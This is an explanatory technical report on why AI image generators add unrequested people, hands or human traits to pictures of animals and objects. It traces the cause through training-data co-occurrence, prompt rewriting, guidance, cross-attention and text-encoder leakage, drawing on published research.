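# Unwanted human features in AI images of animals and objects: the role of training data, content filters and prompt rules

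## How an image generator works and where human features can enter

An image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A user who types "a horse" may get a horse with a rider. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, give this as an example of image generators' general tendency to add things the user never mentioned. An unwanted human feature is a human body part, face, trait or whole person that appears in an image of a non-human subject although nobody requested it.

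Such features take three forms. A whole person can join the scene, as the rider does. A human part can appear on a non-human body, such as fingers on a fox or a nose on a teapot. A non-human character, such as a talking fox in a cartoon, can acquire a gender or an ethnicity that the prompt left open. Kasaei and Rohban instead sort unrequested content into objects, attributes and relations. In their scheme, a rider is an object and an ethnicity is an attribute, but a hand on a fox doesn't fit neatly into either category. Their position paper gives examples but no counts.

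Whether a human feature is unwanted depends on what the user's prompt says and plainly implies. A prompt about paying for a pizza, for example, implies a person who pays. Human-animal hybrids are not unwanted when the user asks for them. OpenAI's researchers show a "furry humanoid skunk" in a jacket, and Google's show a panda dressed as a chef; both pictures give an animal human traits, as the user requested.

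It is hard to say how often unwanted human features appear, because few researchers have counted. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) did so as a side check in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested whether their training method, which makes pictures of people more ethnically varied, also added people where they did not belong. They wrote 80 prompts without people (objects, empty interiors, landscapes, animals, food and the like), made eight images for each, and had a second model answer the question "Is there a visible human person in this image?" Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator that anyone can download, showed a person in 2.2% of the images before the new training and 1.6% after it. The 2.2% is about 14 of 640 images, all from five prompts, which suggests that the fault recurs with particular prompts and is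 absent with most. The question could detect a person in the background of an animal picture, but it was not designed to detect human features on the animal itself, such as fingers or ethnic traits.

The usual tests of image generators would miss all three because they check whether the requested things are present. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, on a set of difficult prompts, it instructed the automatic judge to ignore objects that the prompt did not mention, so if a prompt had asked only for a fox, an image of a fox with a hiker beside it would have passed.

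### From the prompt to the image model

Part of the outcome depends on choices developers make before anyone types a prompt. They collect captioned images and use classifiers, called training-data filters, to remove some of them before training the model on the rest. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the filters for DALL·E 3 targeted graphic sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. A photograph of a keeper holding a fox cub would pass such a filter, so the keeper's hands would stay in the training data. The filter can still have an indirect effect, because removing sexual images, which show people, changes how often people appear in the remaining data.

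When a user types "a fox in a forest", the system first checks the prompt. In the DALL·E 3 system, ChatGPT could decline to write an image prompt, a moderation classifier screened the conversation, and blocklists caught specific terms. This prompt passes. The check can prevent an unwanted human feature only by blocking the whole image, and it cannot add such a feature.

Next, a language model changes or expands the prompt before the image model receives it, and can add a great deal. This step exists because of how the image model was trained. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, point out that people who caption pictures name the main subject and leave out the rest, such as the sink in a kitchen. They therefore built a captioning model that wrote long descriptions, and trained DALL·E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. A model trained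 on long captions does best with long prompts, but users write short ones, so GPT-4 expands each prompt to between 15 and 80 words.

The instructions to GPT-4 include a worked example in which the user's text is "draw a frog playing dominoes". The model answer seats the frog opposite an elderly raccoon and dresses it in a jacket and jeans, although the user didn't mention clothes. In another case, the prompt was about buying a coin-sized pizza with a pizza-sized coin, and the result included an astonished cashier and equally astonished customers in the background. The prompt arguably implies a cashier, but not the other customers.

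For the fox, a rewriter might add moss and morning mist, or it might add a hiker watching from the path. The image model would then draw the hiker, correctly following the text it received. OpenAI calls the harmful version of this over-grounding, meaning that the rewriting adds details where none are needed. The company reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 at times added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human entities. In one case, two human onlookers, with their ethnicity specified, were added to a crowd of potatoes. This is direct evidence from the developer that rewriting can cause the fault in non-human scenes, but the company gave no rate.

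The published gains from prompt rewriting are also little help in judging whether it adds unwanted people. DALL·E 3's score on the difficult prompts rose from 70.4% to 81.0% with expanded prompts, but the judge in that test was instructed to ignore anything extra in the image, so an added bystander could not lower the score.

Rewriting can also take human features out. If a rewriter turned "a fox as sly as a pickpocket" into "a sly-looking fox", the image model would never receive the word "pickpocket" and so would not be prompted to draw one. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight image generators on prompts that mention a thing without asking for it to be shown. With figurative comparisons like this one, the generators wrongly drew the thing in 32% to 62% of images. Those rates are high partly because annotators kept only prompts that had already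 made a generator fail, and the things mentioned included more than people. Prompt expansion reduced the failure somewhat, mostly because the rewriter dropped the word. When the word reached the image model, the thing tended to appear.

The text encoder then turns the words into numbers that the image model can use. Google's Imagen uses T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that, on difficult prompts, people preferred its results to those from CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and text. This stage can blur which word belongs to which thing, so that a property meant for one subject appears on another, an error called attribute leakage. The prompt "a fox beside a bearded fisherman" contains several human words that could leak onto the fox, while "a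 fox in a forest" contains none.

### Diffusion and guidance

The image model in this example is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. In training, developers add random noise to an image and have a network predict the original from the noisy version and the caption. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the original. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, leaving less noise each time. Imagen first generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

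Every pixel counts towards the error, including those that the caption doesn't describe. If many photographs captioned "a horse" show riders, the network lowers its error by restoring riders as well as horses. This co-occurrence, the appearance of two things together in training images, can add a human feature to an image even when the prompt doesn't mention people. Captions that name the rider should help, since the network could then learn to distinguish the two. Betker and colleagues tested how well images matched the text when they used long captions, but not whether such captions reduced unwanted human features.

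Most diffusion systems add guidance, a calculation during generation that pushes the image towards, or away from, a description or a classifier's verdict. The common version comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers randomly drop the caption from some examples, about one in ten in a typical setting, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the system makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

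guided prediction = ε(z) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy image, c the prompt, ε(z) the prediction without the prompt (the unconditional one), ε(z, c) the prediction with it (the conditional one), and w the guidance weight. At w = 1 the formula gives back the conditional prediction and there is no extra push. Above 1, the system exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. Saharia and colleagues found that a higher weight makes images match their prompts better and also makes them oversaturated and unnatural. (Ho and Salimans count w from zero, so their w is one less than this one.)

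The formula has an idealised reading. Each noise prediction approximates, up to a negative factor, the direction in which images become more probable. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x), the probability of the prompt given the image x, is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). The bracketed difference therefore points towards images that make the prompt easier to guess, and the whole formula appears to draw images from a distribution proportional to

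p(x) · p(c|x)^w

A toy calculation shows how this could affect human features. Suppose pictures differ only in whether they show a rider, and that 40% of horse pictures do but only 1% of all pictures. At w = 1, the generator shows a rider in 40% of horse images. At w = 2, the formula gives about 98%, because a rider is strong evidence for the caption "a horse". If people appear in 5% of fox pictures and 30% of all pictures, raising w from 1 to 2 cuts the share of generated fox images with a person from 5% to about 0.6%. On this reading, guidance makes people more frequent when they are more common with the subject than in pictures overall, and less frequent when they are rarer.

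These numbers are invented, and real systems do not follow the ideal exactly. Ho and Salimans warned that the difference between two network outputs need not correspond to any actual classifier. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that neither of two standard procedures for removing the noise produces the idealised distribution. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, showed that the procedure without added randomness instead produces the idealised distribution multiplied by a correction, which depends on how far the conditional and unconditional predictions disagreed along the whole path from noise to image. At guidance weights above 1, the correction lowers the probability of paths with strong disagreement. The 98% is therefore not a forecast, and even the direction of the change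 is a hypothesis, which counting riders at several guidance weights would test.

### After the image is finished

The last step is an output filter, a classifier that checks the finished image and may block it for breaching policy. A fox with human fingers breaches no policy, so it would pass. Output filters can catch a few unwanted human features. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced recognisable public figures whom nobody had named, and OpenAI added an output classifier to catch them. This classifier might block an unrequested celebrity, but it would not block an unrequested stranger.

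Developers can intervene along this route in four ways. Refusing means declining the request before generation begins. Blocking means using a filter to stop an input before it reaches the image model, or to withhold the finished image. In either case, the user gets no picture. Rewriting means changing the text and generating a picture from the new version. Steering means changing the noise removal itself, as OpenAI did when it used a classifier to push DALL·E 3 away from sexual content. Rewriting and steering both produce a picture, and only they can add something to it that the user did not ask for.

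The balance between withholding images and altering them varies even within one product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares two modes on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke the rules before any filtering. The figure was 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request first and can turn a harmful one into a safe one. After filtering, 99.1% of outcomes were safe in the ordinary mode and 99.2% in the thinking mode. These final scores are almost identical even though the ordinary mode relies more on withholding images and the thinking mode more on delivering altered ones.

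OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from later in 2026, does separate the outcomes for the main version of the newer model: 77.0% safe images, 21.9% blocked and 1.09% harmful images that got through. But "safe" means within policy, and such an image can still be far from the request. All of these prompts were adversarial, so the figures don't measure how the model handles ordinary requests for foxes.

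### Generators built into a language model

In the systems described so far, a text prompt goes into a separate image model. ChatGPT has worked differently since March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes its new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The generator is part of the same model that conducts the conversation, whereas DALL·E was a separate diffusion model. The chat model can still refuse a request, and classifiers can still block the prompt or the finished image. The noise removal process and guidance formula described above apply to DALL·E 3, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and should not be assumed to apply to ChatGPT's new generator without evidence.

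According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company trained the model jointly on online images and text, and the model uses the whole conversation, including pictures the user uploads. This may help a user who wants a fox without people, since the user can say "remove the hiker" and the model can work from the earlier image. It also gives human features more ways to enter. If a user uploads a photograph of a daughter and two messages later asks for a fox in a forest, a girl beside the fox might be a mistake or a reasonable guess at what the user wants. With a separate image model, one could settle the question by reading the prompt.

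OpenAI writes in its addendum that images typically contain many details the prompt did not specify, and that it wants the model to fill these in to suit the context, so it does not treat unrequested detail as a fault in itself. The model has to add some details, because a forest needs trees of some kind. Added detail becomes a fault when it gives human features to an animal or object.

It has become harder to find out which stage added an unwanted human feature. Huang and colleagues report that the commercial generators they tested all rewrite prompts internally. Ideogram returns the rewritten text, but OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana do not. If one of those two puts a hiker beside a fox, an outsider cannot tell whether the rewritten prompt included the hiker or the image model added it. Models that anyone can download receive the user's exact prompt, so they are much easier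 to study but less like what most people use.

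## Objects learned together with the people holding them, 2015 to 2020

The source of an unwanted human feature is easier to identify in older, simpler systems. Between 2015 and 2020, several people found arms, fingers and faces in computer-generated pictures of objects and fish. The networks behind those pictures took no text prompt, so there was no text encoder to confuse one word with another and no language model to add a bystander. No safety filter was involved either. The remaining possible sources are the training images and how the networks learned from them.

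### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, described a way to check what an image classifier has learned. A classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each of its labels, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". The three engineers reversed this process. They started from random noise and, without changing the network, adjusted the pixels little by little to raise the score for one label.

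This worked badly until they added a constraint: the image had to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as neighbouring pixels having related colours. One can write the procedure as a search for the image x that maximises

s(x) − λ · R(x)

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for the label, R(x) measures how far the image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and λ is the weight given to R(x).

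For "dumbbell", the search produced dumbbells with a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues inferred that the network had not separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and suggested that "maybe" it had never been shown one without an arm. They did not report checking the training photographs. The search adds whatever raises the score, so it could produce arms even if some of those photographs showed dumbbells alone. If arms appeared in 60% of dumbbell photographs and in few others, an arm would still be evidence for a dumbbell, and the search could add one. The pictures show that the classifier associated arms with dumbbells, but not how often the two appeared together in training.

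### Fingers as evidence of a fish

Researchers did go back to the photographs for the tench, a freshwater fish. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a classifier whose decisions are easy to trace. Brendel and Bethge trained it at the University of Tübingen on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. BagNet calculates how strongly each small square of an image, taken alone, supports each label, then averages the results over the whole image. The squares are at most 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. Because the final score is an average, anyone can read off how much each square contributed, whereas in an ordinary network the effect of one region depends on what is in the others.

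With 33-pixel squares, BagNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images. Brendel and Bethge then searched ImageNet's validation photographs, which they had not used for training, for the squares that gave the most evidence for each label. For the tench, these squares often showed human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people typically hold the fish up to the camera like a trophy.

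Fingers were a useful clue because the validation photographs contained the same trophy poses as the training photographs, so a model that relies on this shortcut scores better on an ordinary accuracy test. *Stranger Things* (2026), which studies how recognition models handle objects outside their usual context, makes the general point that such shortcuts raise scores on familiar kinds of image while hiding failures on rarer combinations.

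BagNet might depend on fingers more than other classifiers do, because it never processes the whole fish at once. Brendel and Bethge tested for this kind of difference, but not specifically on the tench. They covered the squares that mattered most to BagNet and found that four standard networks also became less confident, although the deeper ones were less affected. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) later described altering photographs so that a classifier that processes the whole image would favour the label "tench". Human fingers, and sometimes faces, appeared in some of the altered pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same result with a method based on a diffusion model. These selected examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that using a classifier to steer an image can add human features to an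 animal.

More recent models that handle both images and text also recognise some subjects more accurately when a particular cue is nearby. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 was 22 percentage points more accurate on tenches when there were reeds, and 36 points more accurate on grey whales when there was a fisherman. For GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap on tenches was 5.3 points, again with reeds. Each figure is the largest gap among many candidate cues, so a typical cue has a smaller effect.

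### BigGAN's tenches and microphones

A classifier can learn that fingers suggest a tench, but it does not generate images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers and a label into an image, while a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. The user chooses a label such as "tench" instead of writing a description.

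In July 2020 the blog AI Weirdness published four images that BigGAN had generated for "tench", a type of fish. All four show men holding something green and speckled. None of the fish has a clear head and tail, and the lower fins merge into many pink fingers. The people are easier to recognise than the fish. Of four images for "microphone", three look like people under stage lighting. The fourth might contain a microphone, but the shape could also be a head of grey hair. An earlier AI Weirdness post, *The creepiest images generated by BigGAN* (October 2018), included a "microphone" image that showed a person and no microphone.

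The blog attributes the trouble with microphones to their taking up a tiny part of many training photographs, where the singer or speaker fills most of the frame. It reports similar trouble with flutes and oboes. With the tenches, the labels also contribute. ImageNet attaches one label to a whole photograph, so the word "tench" does not show the network where the fish ends and the hand begins. Checking the labels more carefully would not help, because a photograph of an angler with a tench is correctly labelled.

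The blog's author chose these pictures because they were strange, and four images per label are too few to show how often human features appeared. Some human hybrids may also have causes other than co-occurrence in the training photographs. BigGAN produced heads that were part human and part baby bottle. Babies and bottles do appear together in photographs, but BigGAN also produced "hendogs" and "catflowers", which blend things that people seldom photograph together. The tench is stronger evidence for co-occurrence because Brendel and Bethge had found the hands in photographs from the same collection.

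### Why matching the data reproduces the hands

An invented example shows why a generator would learn to draw hands that nobody requested. Suppose hands appear in 80% of tench photos but 20% of all photos, and a GAN's generator, early in training, draws hands in 20% of its tenches. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated tenches, four out of five tenches without hands are generated. The discriminator can therefore use a missing hand as a sign of a fake, and the generator can reduce its error by drawing more hands. This pressure stops when 80% of the generated tenches have hands.

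Minimizing their own training error also pushes diffusion models to match their training data. Either kind of generator would draw a hand in 80% of its tench images if it matched that data perfectly. A user who wanted only a fish would prefer fewer hands, but training would penalize that.

Guidance can push the figure above the level in the data. In its idealised form, the guidance formula from the previous section can be written in terms of odds:

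odds of a hand = odds in all photos × (odds in tench photos ÷ odds in all photos)^w

With the invented figures, the odds of a hand are 1 to 4 in all photos and 4 to 1 in tench photos, so the ratio in brackets is 16. At guidance weight w = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as in the tench photos. At w = 2, they are 64 to 1, so about 98.5% of generated tench images contain a hand.

The same calculation suggests a limit to cleaning the data. If developers removed enough trophy pictures to bring hands down to 50% of tench photos, while the share in all photos stayed at 20%, guidance at w = 2 would still raise the odds of hands in a generated tench image to 4 to 1, counteracting the removal.

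This form of guidance cannot explain BigGAN's fingers, because Ho and Salimans introduced it four years later. BigGAN had a different control, which Brock and colleagues called the truncation trick. A GAN starts from a list of random numbers, and truncation redraws any number too far from zero. Individual images get better but the set becomes less varied, as the results move towards the most typical output. If the typical tench comes with an angler, truncation could also make hands more common, but the odds formula doesn't apply to truncation.

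Experiments on other kinds of image support the idea that guidance amplifies co-occurrence. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on handwritten digits. They assigned each digit a background colour, which it had in 90% of the images in one version of the dataset and 99% in another. The generated digits had the assigned colour more often than the training images did when guidance was strong, and less often when guidance was weak and there were few noise-removal steps. The same happened with faces in a dataset that linked age to gender.

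The digits are a reasonable analogy for the tench because a background colour, like a hand, is not part of the label. However, Roos and colleagues did not test animals. They also found that the number of steps mattered as well as guidance. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer and varied only the number of steps, the share of images that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Two people using the same trained model with different settings could therefore see a learned association at different strengths.

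### Co-occurrence in current generators

Generators in 2025 and 2026 still add things that usually accompany the subject. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that "a duck" almost always comes with water and "a polar bear" with snow. It also traces which parts of an image each word influences, and in a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" affected the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. A word can therefore add things usually associated with it, even when the prompt doesn't name them.

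*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence, a set of 200 prompts. Each prompt is paired with something that FLUX-dev, a publicly downloadable generator, added unasked in at least two of four images. For example, it added a saucer to "a teacup" and sheet music to "a piano". More than 75% of these additions also recurred in each of two other generators, FLUX-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This suggests that the associations are not specific to one model, although FLUX-schnell and FLUX-dev come from the same developer.

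The 200 prompts cannot show how common the fault is, because Ko and colleagues kept only prompts that produced it. They found half by screening about 600 prompts written by a language model, and the rest by screening about 500 photo captions written by people. Only one prompt, about a kite flying on a beach, has people as its recorded addition. The additions to animal prompts were mostly surroundings, such as ice for a half-submerged polar bear, power lines for a pair of horses by a road, and a pillow for a cat asleep on a bed. However, Ko and colleagues recorded only one addition per prompt, so their records would omit a person who appeared less often than the ice or the power lines.

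Some things appear in an image because they are common in that kind of scene, as planes are at airports. To separate these from things that appear because the prompt mentions them, Huang and colleagues replaced the word for a thing with a blank, generated the image again and counted how often the thing still appeared. Counting hands in images generated from tench prompts that don't mention people would similarly show how often hands appear with the fish. Most of the additions that Ko and colleagues recorded were things that usually appear with the subject, so unwanted human features should be most likely in images of animals and objects that people usually hold, wear or ride.

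Clothing fits this pattern. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows that prompts naming only a product, such as an "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt", could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 return a recognisable real person from the shop photographs in its training data. In one case, the person could be identified by name. This is direct evidence of an unrequested person in a picture of an object, but it comes from a 2022 model and prompts chosen to expose memorised images. Copying a particular photograph is also a more extreme failure than drawing a new hand, because hands are common.

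People can also appear when a prompt names nothing that is usually pictured with them. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines the images that the commercial generator Midjourney produces when it doesn't recognise a prompt. Human figures are among the main motifs, along with birds, trees and flowers, and some images merge humans with animals. This may be because, without usable information in the prompt, the generator draws on its training images as a whole, many of which show people. Midjourney's training data and internal steps are not public, so this remains a guess.

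Image models often fail to separate two things that usually appear together, even when the prompt is designed to separate them. *MMDT* (2025), a set of tests for image and text models, includes prompts that go against frequent pairings. On the part that checks which objects appear, DALL·E 3 scored 51.6%, Flux 55.0% and Amazon's Nova Canvas 63.7%. The testers deliberately made these prompts hard by keeping those on which other models had failed.

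Developers have a reason not to eliminate learned associations altogether. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) points out that these associations let a generator make a detailed picture from a short prompt. They become a problem when they override what the user wrote, as when Stable Diffusion 3.0 kept drawing a blue-green Earth even though the prompt specified another colour. A generator without them would not add an angler to a picture of a tench, but it would also have no basis for putting a duck on water.

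## Words that attach to the wrong subject, 2021 to 2025

BigGAN generated each image from a single label, such as "tench", so it didn't have to match descriptions to different subjects. Free-text prompts, which OpenAI's first DALL·E brought to wide attention in January 2021, let users name several subjects and give each its own properties. Attribute leakage occurs when the generator applies a property to the wrong subject. It can put a human property on an animal even if people and that animal seldom appear together in the training images.

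OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) illustrates the task with a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers. The model has to match each colour to one garment and put every garment on the hedgehog. OpenAI reported that as prompts named more objects, the model tended to confuse objects and colours, and its success rate dropped sharply. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often made the model fail. OpenAI showed only the best 32 of 512 pictures for each prompt, as ranked by another model, so a typical picture was probably worse.

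### Cross-attention step by step

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion pass information from the words to the picture through a calculation called cross-attention. Take the prompt "a woman walking a dog". The text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. The image network divides the unfinished picture into a grid of regions, and each region also has a vector, which represents what the network has put there so far. At every noise-removal step, the network calculates how much each word should influence each region:

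softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers. The network multiplies each region's vector by a learned matrix to get a row of Q, the region's "query". It multiplies each word's vector by two other learned matrices to get a row of K, the word's "key", and a row of V, its "value". QKᵀ contains a score for every pairing of a region with a word, which is high when the query and key match well. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the region's total. The network uses these weights to average the words' values, then updates the region with the result.

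Suppose a region where the dog's face is forming has scores of 3 for "dog", 1 for "woman" and 0 for "walking", ignoring the two articles. Softmax turns these invented scores into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the score for "woman" were 2.5, the weights would be 60%, 37% and 3%, and over a third of the mixture for the dog's face would come from "woman". Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every word has some influence everywhere.

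Some of that influence is useful, because the dog's region needs information about the woman for the leash to reach her hand. But the formula doesn't restrict the word "woman" to one part of the picture or guarantee that she appears in the picture at all.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up these weights for each word, over all layers and steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0, to make a heat map of the word's influence. The maps for nouns overlapped by roughly 60% with outlines that people had drawn around the objects, so they are a fair but imprecise guide. The maps for verbs tended to contain those of their subjects, perhaps because a verb affects both the subject and its surroundings. In the example, "walking" might influence the woman, the dog and the pavement. Adjectives affected the image far beyond the objects they described. When the researchers kept the layout fixed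 and changed only an adjective, the whole picture changed. An adjective meant for a person, such as "bearded" or "smiling", could therefore spread to a nearby animal, although Tang and colleagues did not test this.

### One word with two roles

The first systematic study of such errors, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022), tested OpenAI's second image generator, DALL-E 2. It started from the rule that, in ordinary language, each word in a sentence has one role. In "a fish and a gold ingot", "gold" describes the ingot, so it should not also describe the fish. DALL-E 2 nevertheless drew a golden fish in all 12 images. With the control prompt "a fish and an ingot", it drew no golden fish.

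The researchers built six such pairs of prompts, in which a descriptive word could suit two things but grammatically belonged to one. The property appeared on the wrong thing in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for the controls. In ten further pairs, the name of one thing altered another: "a zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing, but "a zebra and a gravel street" did not. This happened in 92.5% of images, compared with 6.6% for the controls. A third set of 17 prompts used words with two meanings, such as "bat", and about 80% of the images showed both meanings.

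Each control changed little besides the words, so this is good evidence that the words caused the errors. The rates don't measure how often ordinary prompts fail, because Rassin and colleagues wrote the prompts to expose the flaw.

Two of the prompts come close to mixing people with animals. With "a lady bug and a person", the word "lady" in the insect's name affected the person in 11 of 12 images. When the prompt said only "a bug", the person had the same property, presumably being female, in 6 of 12 images, which would be roughly chance. "A person with chicken legs" produced both meanings of the phrase in all 12 images, which put an animal part in a picture of a person. Neither prompt tested whether a human part would appear on an animal.

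Removing the problem word does not always help. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" does not contain the word "crane", yet DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and the machine, and their shapes partly merged. More specific wording worked better, and a prompt for "a fruit bat" over a stadium produced only the animal. In preliminary tests, the much smaller DALL-E mini did not show the fault, and Stable Diffusion showed it less often. Rassin and colleagues suspected that these models looked better because they followed prompts less closely.

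### Missing and mixed subjects

A generator can also leave out a subject or blend it with another. For *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) wrote 276 prompts that paired animals and coloured objects, such as "a cat and a dog", and generated 64 images for each. Stable Diffusion often omitted one of the two subjects. The researchers traced this to cross-attention. If no image region gives a word much weight, the thing it names does not appear.

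Their remedy acts while the picture is forming. At each of the early steps, the system finds the highest weight that each subject's word has in any region, and calculates

loss = max over subjects of (1 − highest weight for that subject)

Attend-and-Excite calculates a loss that is large when at least one subject has no region of its own, then adjusts the unfinished picture slightly to reduce that loss. In a comparison of four methods, 65 people chose the set of pictures that best fitted each prompt. They chose Attend-and-Excite in about 91% of responses for prompts with two animals and 77% to 78% for prompts with objects. The method also improved the matching of colours to objects, although the loss does not measure colour.

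One of the rival methods, Composable Diffusion, often put a dog's face on a cat's body or the reverse. CLIP, which automatically scores how well a picture fits a text, could give a car shaped like a bird a high score for both "a bird" and "a car". A dog with a woman's face might likewise score well for "a woman and a dog", so a developer relying on these scores could miss the fault or even favour it. Chefer and colleagues included no people in their 276 prompts, so how often human and animal subjects blend remains unknown.

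### Errors that begin in the text encoder

Cross-attention can work correctly and still put a human trait on the dog if the vector for "dog" already contains information about the woman. Text encoders mix information between words by design, because a word's meaning depends on context. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this mixing. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, replaced all the others with blanks and generated a picture from the result. If the picture from the "reflection" vectors showed a lake, but a picture from the one-word prompt "reflection" did not, information about the lake had moved into those vectors.

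This happened in about 11% of 15,950 pairs of items from standard test prompts. The figure is approximate because the model's ratings of the pictures matched people's about 81% of the time. Not every case is an error, since a reflection in a lake should involve the lake.

Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts for which an image generator had drawn the wrong meaning of a word despite clear context, such as baseball bats flying around a stadium. In 93% of cases, the wrong meaning was already present in the word's vector. They then encoded the affected phrase by itself and put the resulting vector back into the prompt. This cut the share of wrong pictures from 79% to 20% on FLUX-dev and from 94% to 14% on the related model FLUX-schnell. Giving each item its own box in the picture was less effective, leaving 39% and 43% of pictures wrong, respectively.

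In these experiments, a word for a person could change the meaning of a word for a thing. The prompt "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport. Similar errors occurred in Google's Nano Banana, which outsiders cannot repair in this way. The experiments show that information about a person can enter the vector of another word before any drawing begins, but they do not show a human body part moving onto an animal.

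Word order may matter too. Kaplan and colleagues note that CLIP, Stable Diffusion's encoder, passes information only forwards through a sentence, whereas T5, FLUX's main encoder, passes it both ways. In "a woman walking a dog", CLIP's vector for "dog" could therefore include information from "woman", but not the reverse. Putting the animal first might partly protect it. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* traces leaks in edited pictures to the vector for the end-of-text marker, where such encoders gather properties from the entire prompt. Any image region that gives weight to this marker receives information about both subjects, whatever their order.

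*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) describes how words meant only as lettering on a sign also affect the surrounding scene. In FLUX-2-dev, the scene took on the meaning of the words before the letters became legible. Suppressing that meaning in the early steps and restoring it later for the lettering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A prompt for a fox beside a sign that says "Barber" could test whether the effect adds unwanted people.

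### Leakage between similar animals

For *DeLeaker* (2025), Ventura, Toker and colleagues made the largest collection of leaks between subjects, with 1,130 FLUX-dev images in which, for example, a horse has a cow's ears and mouth. Their prompts named two or three animals, or three fruits or vegetables, that look alike. People confirmed leaks in 23% to 35% of the generated images, depending on the type of prompt. They checked only images that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some leaks.

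The researchers' remedy improved more of the images made from more complex prompts, so they argue that these prompts cause stronger leakage. But leaks were not more frequent in those images. People confirmed them in 27% of images where the animals interacted, compared with 33% for simple pairs of animals.

FLUX processes words and image regions together, without separate cross-attention, so each region gives weight both to words and to other regions. DeLeaker first uses the early weights to locate each animal. It then blocks the horse's regions from using the word "cow", weakens unusually strong links between the two animals' regions, and strengthens the link between each animal and its own name. The table compares DeLeaker with three alternatives on 840 images of animal pairs, judged by an automatic system.

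| Remedy | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeaker | 55.8% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Describing each animal in the prompt | 46.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Telling the generator to keep the animals distinct | 35.5% | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Giving each animal its own box (RPF) | 29.8% | 16.6% | 53.6% |

Human judges rated DeLeaker's pictures as improved in 67.8% of cases, based on a sample from 60 prompts. Ordinary users cannot change a model's weights, so their most practical option is to describe each animal. They can also generate the picture again. Every image in the test started with a leak, but most images from the same kinds of prompt had none, so a new attempt would often remove the fault by chance.

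Ventura and colleagues also tested the parts of DeLeaker separately. Strengthening the link between each animal and its name produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method, while weakening the links between image regions produced only 26% as many. Reducing the influence of words on one another made the results worse. They concluded that the main fault is in how words are matched to image regions, whereas Kaplan and colleagues located it in the text encoder. Both can be right because they studied different errors. The encoder must choose between two meanings of "bat", while "cow" and "horse" are unambiguous words for animals that look alike.

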